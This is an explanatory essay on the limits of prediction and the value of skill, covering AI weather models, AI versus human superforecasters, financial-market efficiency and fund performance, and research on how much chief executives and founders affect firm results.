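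The usual estimate of the limit on useful weather forecasts is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. More recent simulations give slightly longer limits. In a 2019 simulation, cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's level extended useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that no model, whatever its design or training, can usefully forecast individual weather systems once the starting error has grown as large as the weather's normal variation.

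### What AI weather models have gained

Forecasts well inside the limit still had much room to improve. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model whose three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. DeepMind tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024, and its forecasts improved for storm track, strength and wind extent. At the pace of the past 20 years, this improvement would have taken about a decade.

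If cyclone forecast errors doubled every two days, a one-day gain in lead time would mean errors about 29% smaller at any given range. That is modest compared with AI's gains in chess or mathematics, but it can matter a great deal to a town that needs a day to evacuate.

DeepMind can't fully explain why its model does so well with fairly coarse data, with grid squares 28 kilometres across. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for AI weather models in general. Coarse data leave out the small, fast motions through which errors spread. The models can learn how those motions affect large weather systems on average, without reproducing the rapid growth of errors.

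Their evidence includes four official versions of Pangu-Weather, an AI model that forecasts in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, but tiny errors grew much too slowly. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew rapidly, more like they do in physics-based models, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four newer AI models and found that they also reproduce poorly the rapid early growth of very small errors.

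Hassanzadeh and colleagues also recall an old estimate that forecasting the weather purely from past records would take about 10³⁰ years of data. Today's AI models do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day that closely resembled today, so the limit applied only to that method, which neural networks don't use.

The two-week limit might be a similar mistake, and Vonich and Hakim tested this with GraphCast, another DeepMind model. They ran forecasts from the recorded weather at 732 moments in 2020 and compared each with what happened. They then calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, made those changes and repeated the process over progressively longer periods.

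The adjusted starting conditions cut GraphCast's ten-day errors by 86% on average. Vonich and Hakim calculated 61 cases with greater numerical precision, and those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, so the researchers suggested that large-scale weather might be predictable for at least 30 days.

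Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the adjustments required knowing the later weather. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim reported a more damaging result in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting conditions alone and used hindsight to adjust GraphCast itself. This reduced its error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting conditions. Because both changes fit the known weather about equally well, a good fit is weak evidence that either is correct. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer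 limit. The true limit may still be longer than two weeks, but their experiments are no longer a strong reason to think so.

### Expertise that removes little uncertainty

A field can take decades to master and still leave its experts unable to predict much. An archaeologist might need to know several dead languages, many styles of pottery and the chemistry of soils to judge whether a ruined building was a temple or a granary. Suppose all this knowledge moves the odds from 50–50 to 60–40. Information theory measures the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question, in bits, as

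H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At 50–50 odds the uncertainty is 1 bit, and at 60–40 it is 0.97 bits, so the archaeologist has removed only 3% of it. Moving the odds to 90–10 would remove 53%. There may be as many levels of skill between a first-year student and this archaeologist as there are between a beginner and a master at Go, but the archaeologist will still be wrong four times in ten.

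The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well experts can predict people's lives. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Researchers had collected nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 American families between a child's birth and age nine. The organisers asked 160 teams to use these data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams could see the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored the predictions on other families.

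The best predictions explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variation makes the typical error only about 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average for every child. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. Errors also varied much more by family than by method, so a cleverer method would probably not have helped much with the same data.

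The teams in the Challenge might have predicted considerably better if they had known more about the families. A few thousand families is a small sample for 13,000 variables, and the teams knew nothing about what happened to the children after age nine. Irreducible uncertainty is always relative to the information available, so the Challenge shows only how little these records could predict.

### AI against trained forecasters

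The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect world events to be similarly hard to predict. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that chance plays a large part in these events and that good human forecasters are already close to the best possible accuracy.

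By July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander was ready to say that humans no longer led AI at predicting world events. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes systems that have an ordinary language model do lengthy research before it gives a probability. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person whose measured record is among the most accurate at predicting world events.

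Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, which the institute runs, includes "dataset" questions about figures such as share prices and "market" questions from forecasting platforms. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

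The difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, so luck could easily account for it. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how the superforecasters would compare on later questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a two-year-old snapshot of human forecasts is not a live competitor. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objection to how the humans worked is strong because they forecast largely alone and updated little, and experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. It also complains that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are closer to sports statistics than to the problems its clients bring.

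Forecasters on ForecastBench could see a recent market price for each market question, and some may have copied it. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the price provided. ForecastBench's own models scored 68.1 with the prices and 51.5 without them, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. The superforecasters saw prices too, so the comparison wasn't one-sided, but a high score on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement.

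Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a better test. It recruits ten professional forecasters, hides their forecasts from the AI systems ("bots") and compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots on the same questions. In most cases, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals.

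| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points per question has a p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that they were better forecasters. The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could have had a modest real advantage.

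Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The bots' result also depended on choosing good bots, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

An AI also won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that this was the first AI victory in the seasonal Cup. Bots held five of the top ten places in late August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, but he compares the Cup to an exhibition match. When many bots enter a tournament, the winner is likely to have benefited from luck as well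 as skill.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, though narrowly. AI has caught up with trained forecasters, including a team of ten, but has not clearly surpassed them. The tests also extend beyond geopolitics, since Metaculus includes questions on topics such as Tesla's deliveries and OpenAI's plans to sell shares.

### Ceiling or passing point

We would expect parity between humans and AI if both had reached the limit of what anyone can forecast, but also if a steadily improving AI had just caught up with people who still had plenty of room to improve.

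Metaculus's spring results suggest that the bots and the professionals were not both at the limit of prediction. Two perfect forecasters with the same information would give every outcome the same probability and so tie on every question. But Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions and that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The confidence interval implies that scores on individual questions typically differed by about 18 points, which means that one side gave the outcome roughly 1.2 times the probability that the other did. At least one side could therefore have improved, unless it lacked information that the other had.

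There are other reasons to expect better AI forecasts. De Neufville says that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, but some systems still can't read web pages that people can. The best of Metaculus's own bots in the spring used GPT-5.1, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, which checked the Navier–Stokes proof.

The trend isn't uniform, however. Metaculus has also entered simple bots in its Cup, each built on one language model with a news search. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one finished 37th of the 51 people and bots who answered most of the questions in summer 2025, and another finished 33rd of 54 in spring 2026. Most of the systems that caught up with the professionals were more elaborate, so part of the progress came from better research methods and may not continue at the same pace.

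A clear answer will take many more questions. The spring comparison used 99 questions and had a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Reducing that to one point would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 seasons of that size. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. That round would be most informative if the superforecasters could work in teams and update their forecasts, as Good Judgment wants.

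If AI forecasters improved until they led such teams by several points, season after season, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong. If much stronger models only matched the humans, and averaging their forecasts didn't improve on either, both would probably be near the limit. Measuring how much earlier an AI reaches a given accuracy, as DeepMind did with hurricanes, would also help. If small uncertainties in politics grow as they do in weather, even a far better forecaster might gain only a few weeks of lead time.

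### Controlling what one can't predict

A limit on prediction need not limit what a capable agent can achieve, because people often control things they can't predict. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a fingertip will lean a minute from now, but with practice most people can keep it upright by moving their hand whenever it starts to tip.

The forecast formula shows why frequent correction works. Suppose deviations from a desired path double every two days, and an agent measures and corrects them once a day. A deviation grows by about 41% between corrections, so any correction that removes more than about 29% of it leaves it smaller than it was the day before. The agent can repeat this indefinitely without forecasting more than one day ahead. New disturbances will still push the system off course, but their effects won't have time to grow very large.

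Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann hoped to control the weather. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled in *Infinite in All Directions* that von Neumann expected scientists to predict the stable processes in the atmosphere and control the unstable ones with small nudges. Chaos gives small nudges large effects. If a nudge's effect doubles every two days, it grows 32-fold in ten days. But to get a particular result in ten days, an agent has to predict what the nudge will do over that time, and errors in that prediction grow just as fast. Vonich and Hakim found small changes that greatly altered GraphCast's ten-day forecasts, but only with hindsight.

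Frequent corrections avoid this problem, but they require sensors and enough force to push the system back. A heating system with a thermostat has both, so it can keep a room at 20 degrees without forecasting next week's weather, but nobody has a comparable way to control a hurricane.

In human affairs, some people can already decide what others can only forecast. At the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, for example, the committee members who set the interest rate could vote to cut it. According to Good Judgment, its superforecasters were certain of a cut before the meeting, while an AI system that the Financial Times tested put the chance below 90% at one point.

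An AI that only gives advice would be fully subject to the limits on forecasting. One that could also act, see the results and correct its course would depend much less on long-range forecasts. But it would need authority, money or physical equipment, which skill at forecasting doesn't automatically provide. People can also resist being steered, especially if they notice what the AI is trying to do.

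## Financial markets, where competition removes the advantage it rewards

A trader who acts on a forecast changes the price. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, one trader works out that they are worth $110, and every 10,000 shares the trader buys raise the price by $1. If the trader stops at $108, they have bought 80,000 shares at an average of $104, and they gain $480,000 once everyone else learns what the shares are worth.

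A second trader who reaches the same conclusion a day later can buy only 20,000 shares before the price reaches $110. They pay $109 on average and gain $20,000. Both traders did the same work and were right, but the first earned 24 times as much. In chess, by contrast, the best move is just as strong if other players have already found it.

### Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox

If traders kept doing this until no mispriced shares remained, prices would reflect everything anyone could find out. In 1980 the economists Grossman and Stiglitz showed, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, why a market can't settle in that state when research costs money. If prices reflect everything, nobody has a reason to pay for research. But if nobody does any research, prices reflect none of what it would uncover, so a trader can profit by starting.

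Their model has a safe asset and a risky one. Part of the risky asset's return is something a trader can learn by paying a cost, c, and the rest is unknowable. Traders who don't pay try to work out from the price what the others have learned, but random changes in supply also move the price, so they can't be sure. As more traders pay, the price reveals more, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed ones to profit from. Traders stop switching when the informed, after paying for their research, are no better off than everyone else. At that point

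uninformed trader's typical error / informed trader's typical error = e^(ac)

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.05, for example, traders who do no research have errors only about 5% larger than those who do. Halving the cost of research halves that gap to about 2.5%, so cheaper research makes prices harder to beat.

All the traders in the model have the same abilities and pay the same cost. A trader who could do far better research than anyone else would still make a profit, at least until others caught up.

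### Luck and skill among mutual funds

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, start from a constraint they call equilibrium accounting. All investors together own the whole market. If passive investors hold the market and earn its return, active investors must also earn that return on average, before costs. Any active investor who beats the market does so at the expense of other active investors, and after costs active investors as a group must earn less than the market.

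Actively managed American share funds fit this description closely between 1984 and 2006. Fama and French compared them with passive portfolios that had a similar mix of shares, for example in small or cheap companies. Before expenses, the money in active funds earned within about 0.1 percentage points a year of these benchmarks. After expenses, it earned 0.8 to 1.0 points a year less.

Even when the average is near zero, some managers could be good, with other managers' losses offsetting their gains. To look for them, Fama and French took the records of 3,156 funds and subtracted each fund's average lead over its benchmark, or added back its average shortfall. This simulated an industry in which every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. They then drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and calculated how well each fund would have appeared to perform. Repeating this 10,000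 times showed how good or bad funds could look through luck alone.

Real funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every rank. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year, enough to earn most managers a strong reputation. Yet the simulated funds at the same rank did better in about nine runs out of ten. Only the top 3% or so of real funds matched the simulations, and that group probably includes both skilled and lucky managers, whom investors can't tell apart.

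Fund returns showed more evidence of skill, both good and bad, before expenses than after. Fama and French estimate that managers' true contributions have a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year, so only about one manager in six adds more than 1.25%. The typical standard error for a single fund was much larger, at 3.4 points. A manager who added 1.25% a year would therefore have only about a 64% chance of being ahead of the benchmark, before expenses, over the fund's whole record. Raising that chance to 95% would take a record about 20 times as long as the average, which was a little over nine years.

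The test may be too strict. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, show that it handles young funds badly. Its simulations draw months at random, and a draw can include very few from a young fund's short life. Returns over so few months can be very high by chance, so the simulations overstate the effect of luck and make skilled managers harder to detect. An earlier test by Kosowski and colleagues found skill too easily. With Harvey and Liu's corrections, the evidence for managers who beat the market lies somewhere between the two tests' results.

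A few good years can be misleading evidence of a fund's skill. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, found that 29% of the large-company funds in the top quarter in 2023 stayed there for both of the next two years, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. The equivalent figure in the previous year's scorecard was zero.

Skill looks even less likely as the explanation over longer periods. Only 6% of the large-company funds in the top quarter over the three years to the end of 2022 were in the top quarter over the next three years, compared with 49% of those that had been in the bottom quarter. Luck alone would have given both groups about the same chance, so the likelier explanation is again that investors came to favour different kinds of share.

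Markets that fewer professionals study might offer more to a skilled manager. In the first half of 2026, according to Ganti and colleagues, only 38% of emerging-market funds did worse than their index, compared with 67% of funds that invest in large American companies. Six months is too short to establish a lasting difference, and some of the better results in other categories may have come from funds holding shares outside their index.

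Fees explain only part of managers' poor record investing in large American companies. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 67% of the accounts that professionals managed for institutions did worse than the S&P 500 in 2025 even before fees. This is consistent with equilibrium accounting, which concerns the average dollar. Most accounts can trail the index if a few giant companies produce much of its gain and most managers hold less of them than the index does.

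Very few funds stay ahead over long periods. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) reports that 66% of the active funds that specialised in large, fast-growing American companies 20 years ago have since closed. Fewer than 1% beat their passive rivals over that time.

### Who gains from a manager's skill

Investors can earn nothing extra from a manager who is very skilled. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, explain how. Good results attract new money, but a larger fund is harder to invest well, because its orders move prices further and its manager runs out of good ideas. Money keeps arriving until

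manager's edge − trading costs per dollar − fee = 0

Suppose managers charge 1% a year and each $1 billion in a fund adds one percentage point to its trading costs. The table shows where three managers would end up. Their "edge" is how far they would beat the market with a very small fund, before costs.

| Manager's edge | Size of fund | Investors' gain over the market | Manager's fees per year |
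|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1 billion | 0% | $10 million |
| 3% | $2 billion | 0% | $20 million |
| 5% | $4 billion | 0% | $40 million |

The three managers differ in skill, which shows in their fees but not in their investors' returns. In an earlier version of the paper, Berk and Green (2002) estimated that the data were consistent with 80% of managers having at least enough skill to earn back their fees.

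Fama and French tested this model and rejected most of its predictions. The model predicts that investors will break even after costs, but they fell short by almost 1% a year. It also predicts that investors will leave bad managers, which would result in fewer bad managers running large funds, but Fama and French found no sign of this.

Other evidence fits Berk and Green's model better. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimate that 75% of funds neither beat nor trail their benchmarks after expenses, as the model predicts. They also find a significant share of skilled managers before 1996 and almost none by 2006. Stronger competition could explain that decline, and so could large inflows into the funds that had done well.

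Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model also has a technical problem, because it mishandles what happens when a fund's own gains and losses move the fund away from its best size. Still, the basic mechanism is plausible even if investors are slower to leave bad funds than the model assumes. Under that mechanism, a manager's skill can bring a steep return in fees while investors receive almost none of the benefit.

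A little skill can also be worth a great deal of money when it is applied to a large fund. A manager who adds 1% a year to a $5 million fund produces $50,000 a year, which might not pay for one analyst. The same 1% on a $10 billion fund is $100 million. An extra 1% matters to savers too, since $100,000 grows to about $574,000 in 30 years at 6% a year but to about $761,000 at 7%.

The American funds studied by Morningstar (2026) held about $29 trillion, so an extra 1% return on that amount would be $290 billion a year. No manager could earn that much extra on the whole amount, because other investors would have to lose it. But sums like these explain why firms spend so heavily on research that improves their forecasts only slightly.

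### Medallion

The Medallion fund, run by the firm that mathematician Jim Simons founded in 1982, Renaissance Technologies, is the strongest evidence that skill can beat the market by a wide margin. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that the fund averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, without a single losing year. If each year had been a coin toss, the chance of 31 gains in a row would have been about one in two billion, so luck would be very unlikely to produce that record even among many thousands of funds.

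The Medallion fund was right on only about 50.75% of its trades, but it made millions of them, and by Grinold's law a large number of trades can make up for poor accuracy. If the trades were independent and equal in size, the fund would need about 12,000 of them for a 95% chance of finishing ahead, and after a million trades a loss would be practically impossible.

Simons believed Medallion's algorithms would stop working if the fund grew too large. According to Fortune (2024), the fund stopped taking new money from clients in 1993, removed its outside investors in 2005 and paid out its profits every year, which kept it at around $10 billion. It couldn't have grown indefinitely, because at 66% a year, $10 billion would exceed the $29 trillion in Morningstar's study within 16 years.

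Renaissance also ran larger funds for the public, with ordinary results. In 2020 Medallion gained 76% while the public funds had double-digit losses. Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* quotes the finance professor Bradford Cornell, who found the public funds' returns "in no way comparable to Medallion". The same firm, with access to much of the same talent, apparently couldn't repeat Medallion's success with strategies that had room for more money.

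Medallion fits Berk and Green's account in one respect, since the gains went mostly to the people with the skill. The Economist's *A life’s rich tapestry* puts its trading profits since 1988 at $100 billion, mostly for employees. That averages a little over $3 billion a year, which made Medallion's owners extremely rich but is small relative to the market. Its record suggests that returns to skill in markets can be steep at skill levels well above the typical fund manager's, as long as the amount invested stays small.

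### AI traders

Prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, are much smaller than stock markets, so a good trader runs out of profitable bets sooner. In July 2026 the founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets. Alexander asked whether the system could multiply its money by a similar factor again, to about $200 billion. The founder said no, because it had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest.

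A second founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed to do equally well whether the market rose or fell. Alexander believes these accounts, but they come from people with forecasting systems to sell. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to report their results.

An AI could make the Kalshi profits without better judgement than a human expert's. Alexander points out that a person may spend hours finding a mispriced bet and building a model of it, but then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets a week. Its advantage may therefore come mostly from cheap labour, which would explain how it could make so much money when the best AI and human forecasters were about equally accurate.

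Results from ForecastBench look much less promising for AI traders. Dominus tested 527 forecasters, most of them AI systems, against market prices on the same questions, and none reliably beat the market. With that many forecasters, a few will seem to beat it by luck, so Dominus required stronger evidence than for a single comparison.

Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came close, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before this correction. Others had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, so they are not just the luckiest names on a long list. Both may well have a real edge, but most of the field did worse than the market price they were given. ForecastBench's own models would have raised their score from 68.1 to about 70.9 by submitting that price unchanged.

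The founders' profits could still be real, because the benchmark differs from trading in two ways. It compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, which is ten days newer than the price the forecasters saw. It also scores forecasters on every question, and in about half of the market questions the price was already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A trader can ignore those questions and bet only where the price looks wrong. Dominus found that forecasters did best, relative to the market, when its price was close to 50%. An AI could therefore forecast less accurately than the market on average and still make money by choosing its bets well.

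It would probably find fewer such bets in markets that professionals watch closely. Dominus describes a Financial Times test in which an AI only matched the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Grossman and Stiglitz's model implies that other markets will also become harder to beat as AI makes research cheaper. Alexander got a forecast on the future of the common cold, with 212 sources, in five minutes for $8. Research at that price can pay for itself on a very small bet, but anyone else considering the same bet can buy it too.

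## How much chief executives and founders determine a firm's results

A trader can act on a good idea with one order, but a chief executive needs staff, suppliers and customers to go along with it, in a firm that mostly took shape before the executive arrived. The value of skill at the top therefore depends on how much the person in charge can affect the firm's results.

Suppose a firm makes $100 million a year in profit and its chief executive's decisions determine a fifth of that. An executive whose decisions are 10% better adds $2 million. If those decisions determined four-fifths of the profit, the same improvement would add $8 million. Nobody can observe this fraction directly, so researchers either look for differences in profit that coincide with particular executives or study what happens when an executive is suddenly gone.

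### Dividing up the differences in profit

Variance decomposition divides the differences in profit into shares for the year, the industry, the firm and the chief executive. Researchers usually measure profit as return on assets, which is a year's profit divided by the value of what the firm owns. They calculate how much of the variation the year explains, then how much more the industry explains, then the firm, and finally the executive. If a firm usually earns 6%, a new executive adds to the executive share if the firm earns 9% or 3% under them, but not if it still earns 6%.

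In 1972 the sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor applied this method to 167 large American companies and credited leaders with about 15% of the differences in profit margins. Quigley and Graffin (2017) write in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* that most later estimates have also been near 15%.

The order of the steps makes a big difference. In Quigley and Graffin's data, executives account for 18% of the variation if they come last but 53% if they come first. Most executives run only one firm in the data, so putting them first also gives them credit for working at a profitable firm in a profitable industry. Putting them last credits them only with the variation that the other factors leave unexplained, which may be too little for someone whose long tenure helped to set the firm's average.

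In 2003, Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tried to separate the effect of executives from that of their firms by following executives who moved between firms. They found that executives had large effects on both performance and policy. But *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) reports that a later study with a larger sample couldn't replicate this. Firms also choose whom they hire. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2012) points out that a board that wants to borrow more may pick someone with experience of managing debt. The borrowing that follows then looks like the executive's personal style, although the board already wanted it.

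### How much of the executive's share is luck

In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza tested a method for estimating how much executives affect profits. He replaced the profits in a large American data set with random numbers and kept everything else the same. Executives could not have influenced the random numbers, but the method still attributed 13.3% of the variation to executives, compared with 17.7% for the real profits. Fitza concluded that only about 4% to 5% was clearly distinguishable from chance.

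Random numbers averaged over a few years rarely match a firm's long-run average exactly, and the method attributes every such gap to the executive. If luck is independent from year to year, the share that executives get from pure noise is, on average,

(number of executives − number of firms) / (number of yearly results − 1)

Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise with 3,627 executives, 1,399 firms and 20,348 yearly results. The formula gives 2,228 / 20,347, or 11.0%, matching their simulations. The table shows their results with the standard method and with multilevel modelling, which allows for the noise in averages based on few results.

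| Share of variation | Real profits, standard | Random numbers, standard | Real profits, multilevel | Random numbers, multilevel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2.5% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Industry | 9.3% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Firm | 25.8% | 5.8% | 21.1% | 0.1% |
| Chief executive | 18.0% | 11.0% | 21.8% | 0.1% |
| Unexplained | 44.4% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 99.7% |

Fitza subtracted too much for luck. All the variation in random numbers is luck, but the four factors explain more than half of the variation in the real data. If luck is only as large as the unexplained part suggests, then by the same arithmetic it accounts for about 6 of the executives' 18 percentage points, leaving about 12. Quigley and Graffin get a similar figure, 13%, using a standard statistical correction.

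These corrections still assume that a firm's luck in one year is independent of its luck in the next. But a new executive may launch a product that a predecessor developed or, like Mary Barra at General Motors, inherit a recall of faulty ignition switches. Such luck can last for most of a tenure. Suppose luck typically moves a firm's return by 5 points in a year. Over five years, it will typically move the average return by 2.2 points if each year's luck is independent, but by 3.9 points if luck in neighbouring years has a correlation of 0.7. *How much do CEOs really matter?* (Fitza, 2017), a reply to Quigley and Graffin, argues that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of executives is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method one uses.

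Quigley and Graffin had acknowledged this kind of luck but expected it to cancel out over many executives, because it can hide a real difference as easily as create one. Independent luck does cancel out in an average, but they were measuring the spread across executives, which luck widens, just as it widens the spread of teams' results in a sports league.

The true effect of chief executives on firm performance probably lies between the two sides' estimates. In *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023) used a model in which a firm's performance persists from year to year. They reject the claim that the effect is nearly indistinguishable from chance, as well as some estimates much larger than Quigley and Graffin's.

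*Contextualized CEO Effect* cites recent evidence that the effect of executives is negligible under the harder test of predicting results that were not used to fit the model. Written information about executives' careers and their firms' circumstances explained another 3.5% of the variation in performance when added to the model. Executives could still matter more than that, since a board may be unable to tell in advance who will do well.

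### Illness and sudden death

A hospital stay takes an executive away from a firm for reasons that usually have nothing to do with its business. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched Danish hospital records to the chief executives of 12,753 firms and compared each firm's results in years when its chief executive was ill with its results in years when the same executive was well. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level.

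A long hospital stay usually means a much longer absence from work. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who had no stay. The loss of profit is still large for one person's absence, and hospital stays by other senior managers had about half the effect.

Trouble at the firm might have made the executives ill, so Bennedsen and colleagues repeated the analysis with illnesses that doctors don't link to stress. They also repeated it with only the deadliest diseases, because an executive is unlikely to delay treatment for these until business is quiet. The results were similar both times.

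Studies of sudden deaths measure something different, because the firm soon replaces the executive. Jenter and colleagues studied 152 such deaths at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. Share prices fell by an average of 1.0% over the four days around the news, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. But they fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. Part of this was ordinary volatility, but the typical movement was about 3.6 percentage points larger than usual.

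When a founder who still ran the firm died, the firm's shares fell by an average of 5.9% if the founder was under 59 and rose by an average of 7.0% if the founder was over 65. Investors' judgement seems to have been good. Over the next three years, the third of firms with the worst share-price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar firms, while the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

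Average profitability hardly changed after these deaths, but the wide spread in results across firms suggests that executives do matter, and that good and bad changes of leader roughly cancelled out. An earlier study of 109 deaths also found little change in average profitability.

Illness, by contrast, reduced profits on average. A firm with a sick executive has nobody fully in charge, while a firm whose executive has died gets a successor from much the same pool of candidates. The hospital study therefore shows the value of having an executive at all, and the death study shows how much executives differ. The type of firm probably matters too, because deaths at mostly private Danish companies did reduce profits.

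### Why founders are harder to replace

The death of a founder does much more damage. Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, compared 205 Norwegian firms whose majority owner died with similar firms whose owner lived. The firms that lost their founder were twice as likely to go bankrupt, and after four or five years they showed no sign of catching up.

The published version of the research, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths and puts the average loss of sales at larger start-ups at about 60%. Any sudden change of leader could disrupt a young firm, so Becker and Hvide also looked at firms that lost a chief executive who wasn't a founder. The damage was much smaller. It was also smaller when the founder had put in money but didn't work at the firm, according to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an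 entrepreneur?*

One explanation is that founders build firms around their own abilities. They hire people and buy equipment that suit how they work, so the staff become less productive without them. The Norwegian evidence fits this, because sales fell by more than employment. Founders also tend to set the strategy and run daily operations, which larger firms divide among owners, a board and several managers. In the American data, share prices after a sudden death fell by 6.7% at the smallest third of firms but rose by 1.6% at the largest third.

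But a founder could make their main contribution early on. Becker and Hvide give the example of a restaurant whose founder chooses the location, menu and staff, after which somebody else might run it just as well. They also mention a study of 156 fast-growing companies that later went public. Almost none changed their line of business, but they often changed managers, so the idea seems to have mattered more than the team. However, the sample included only successful companies, so it would have missed start-ups that collapsed without their founders.

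Established private firms can depend heavily on their owners. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019), in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, used American tax records to study owners who earned more than $1 million a year and died before old age. After they died, their firms' profits fell by 82% compared with similar firms. After an owner retired, profits fell by 83%.

These figures exaggerate how much the businesses shrank. Many owners take their pay as profit because the tax is lower, while a hired manager's pay counts as a cost. If a firm makes $1.2 million before paying anyone to run it, and a new manager costs $900,000, its profit falls by 75% even if its sales stay the same. Smith and colleagues also count an owner's contacts, reputation and ability to get favourable terms as part of the owner's contribution. A dentist's patients may leave when the dentist retires, even if the replacement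 is a better dentist.

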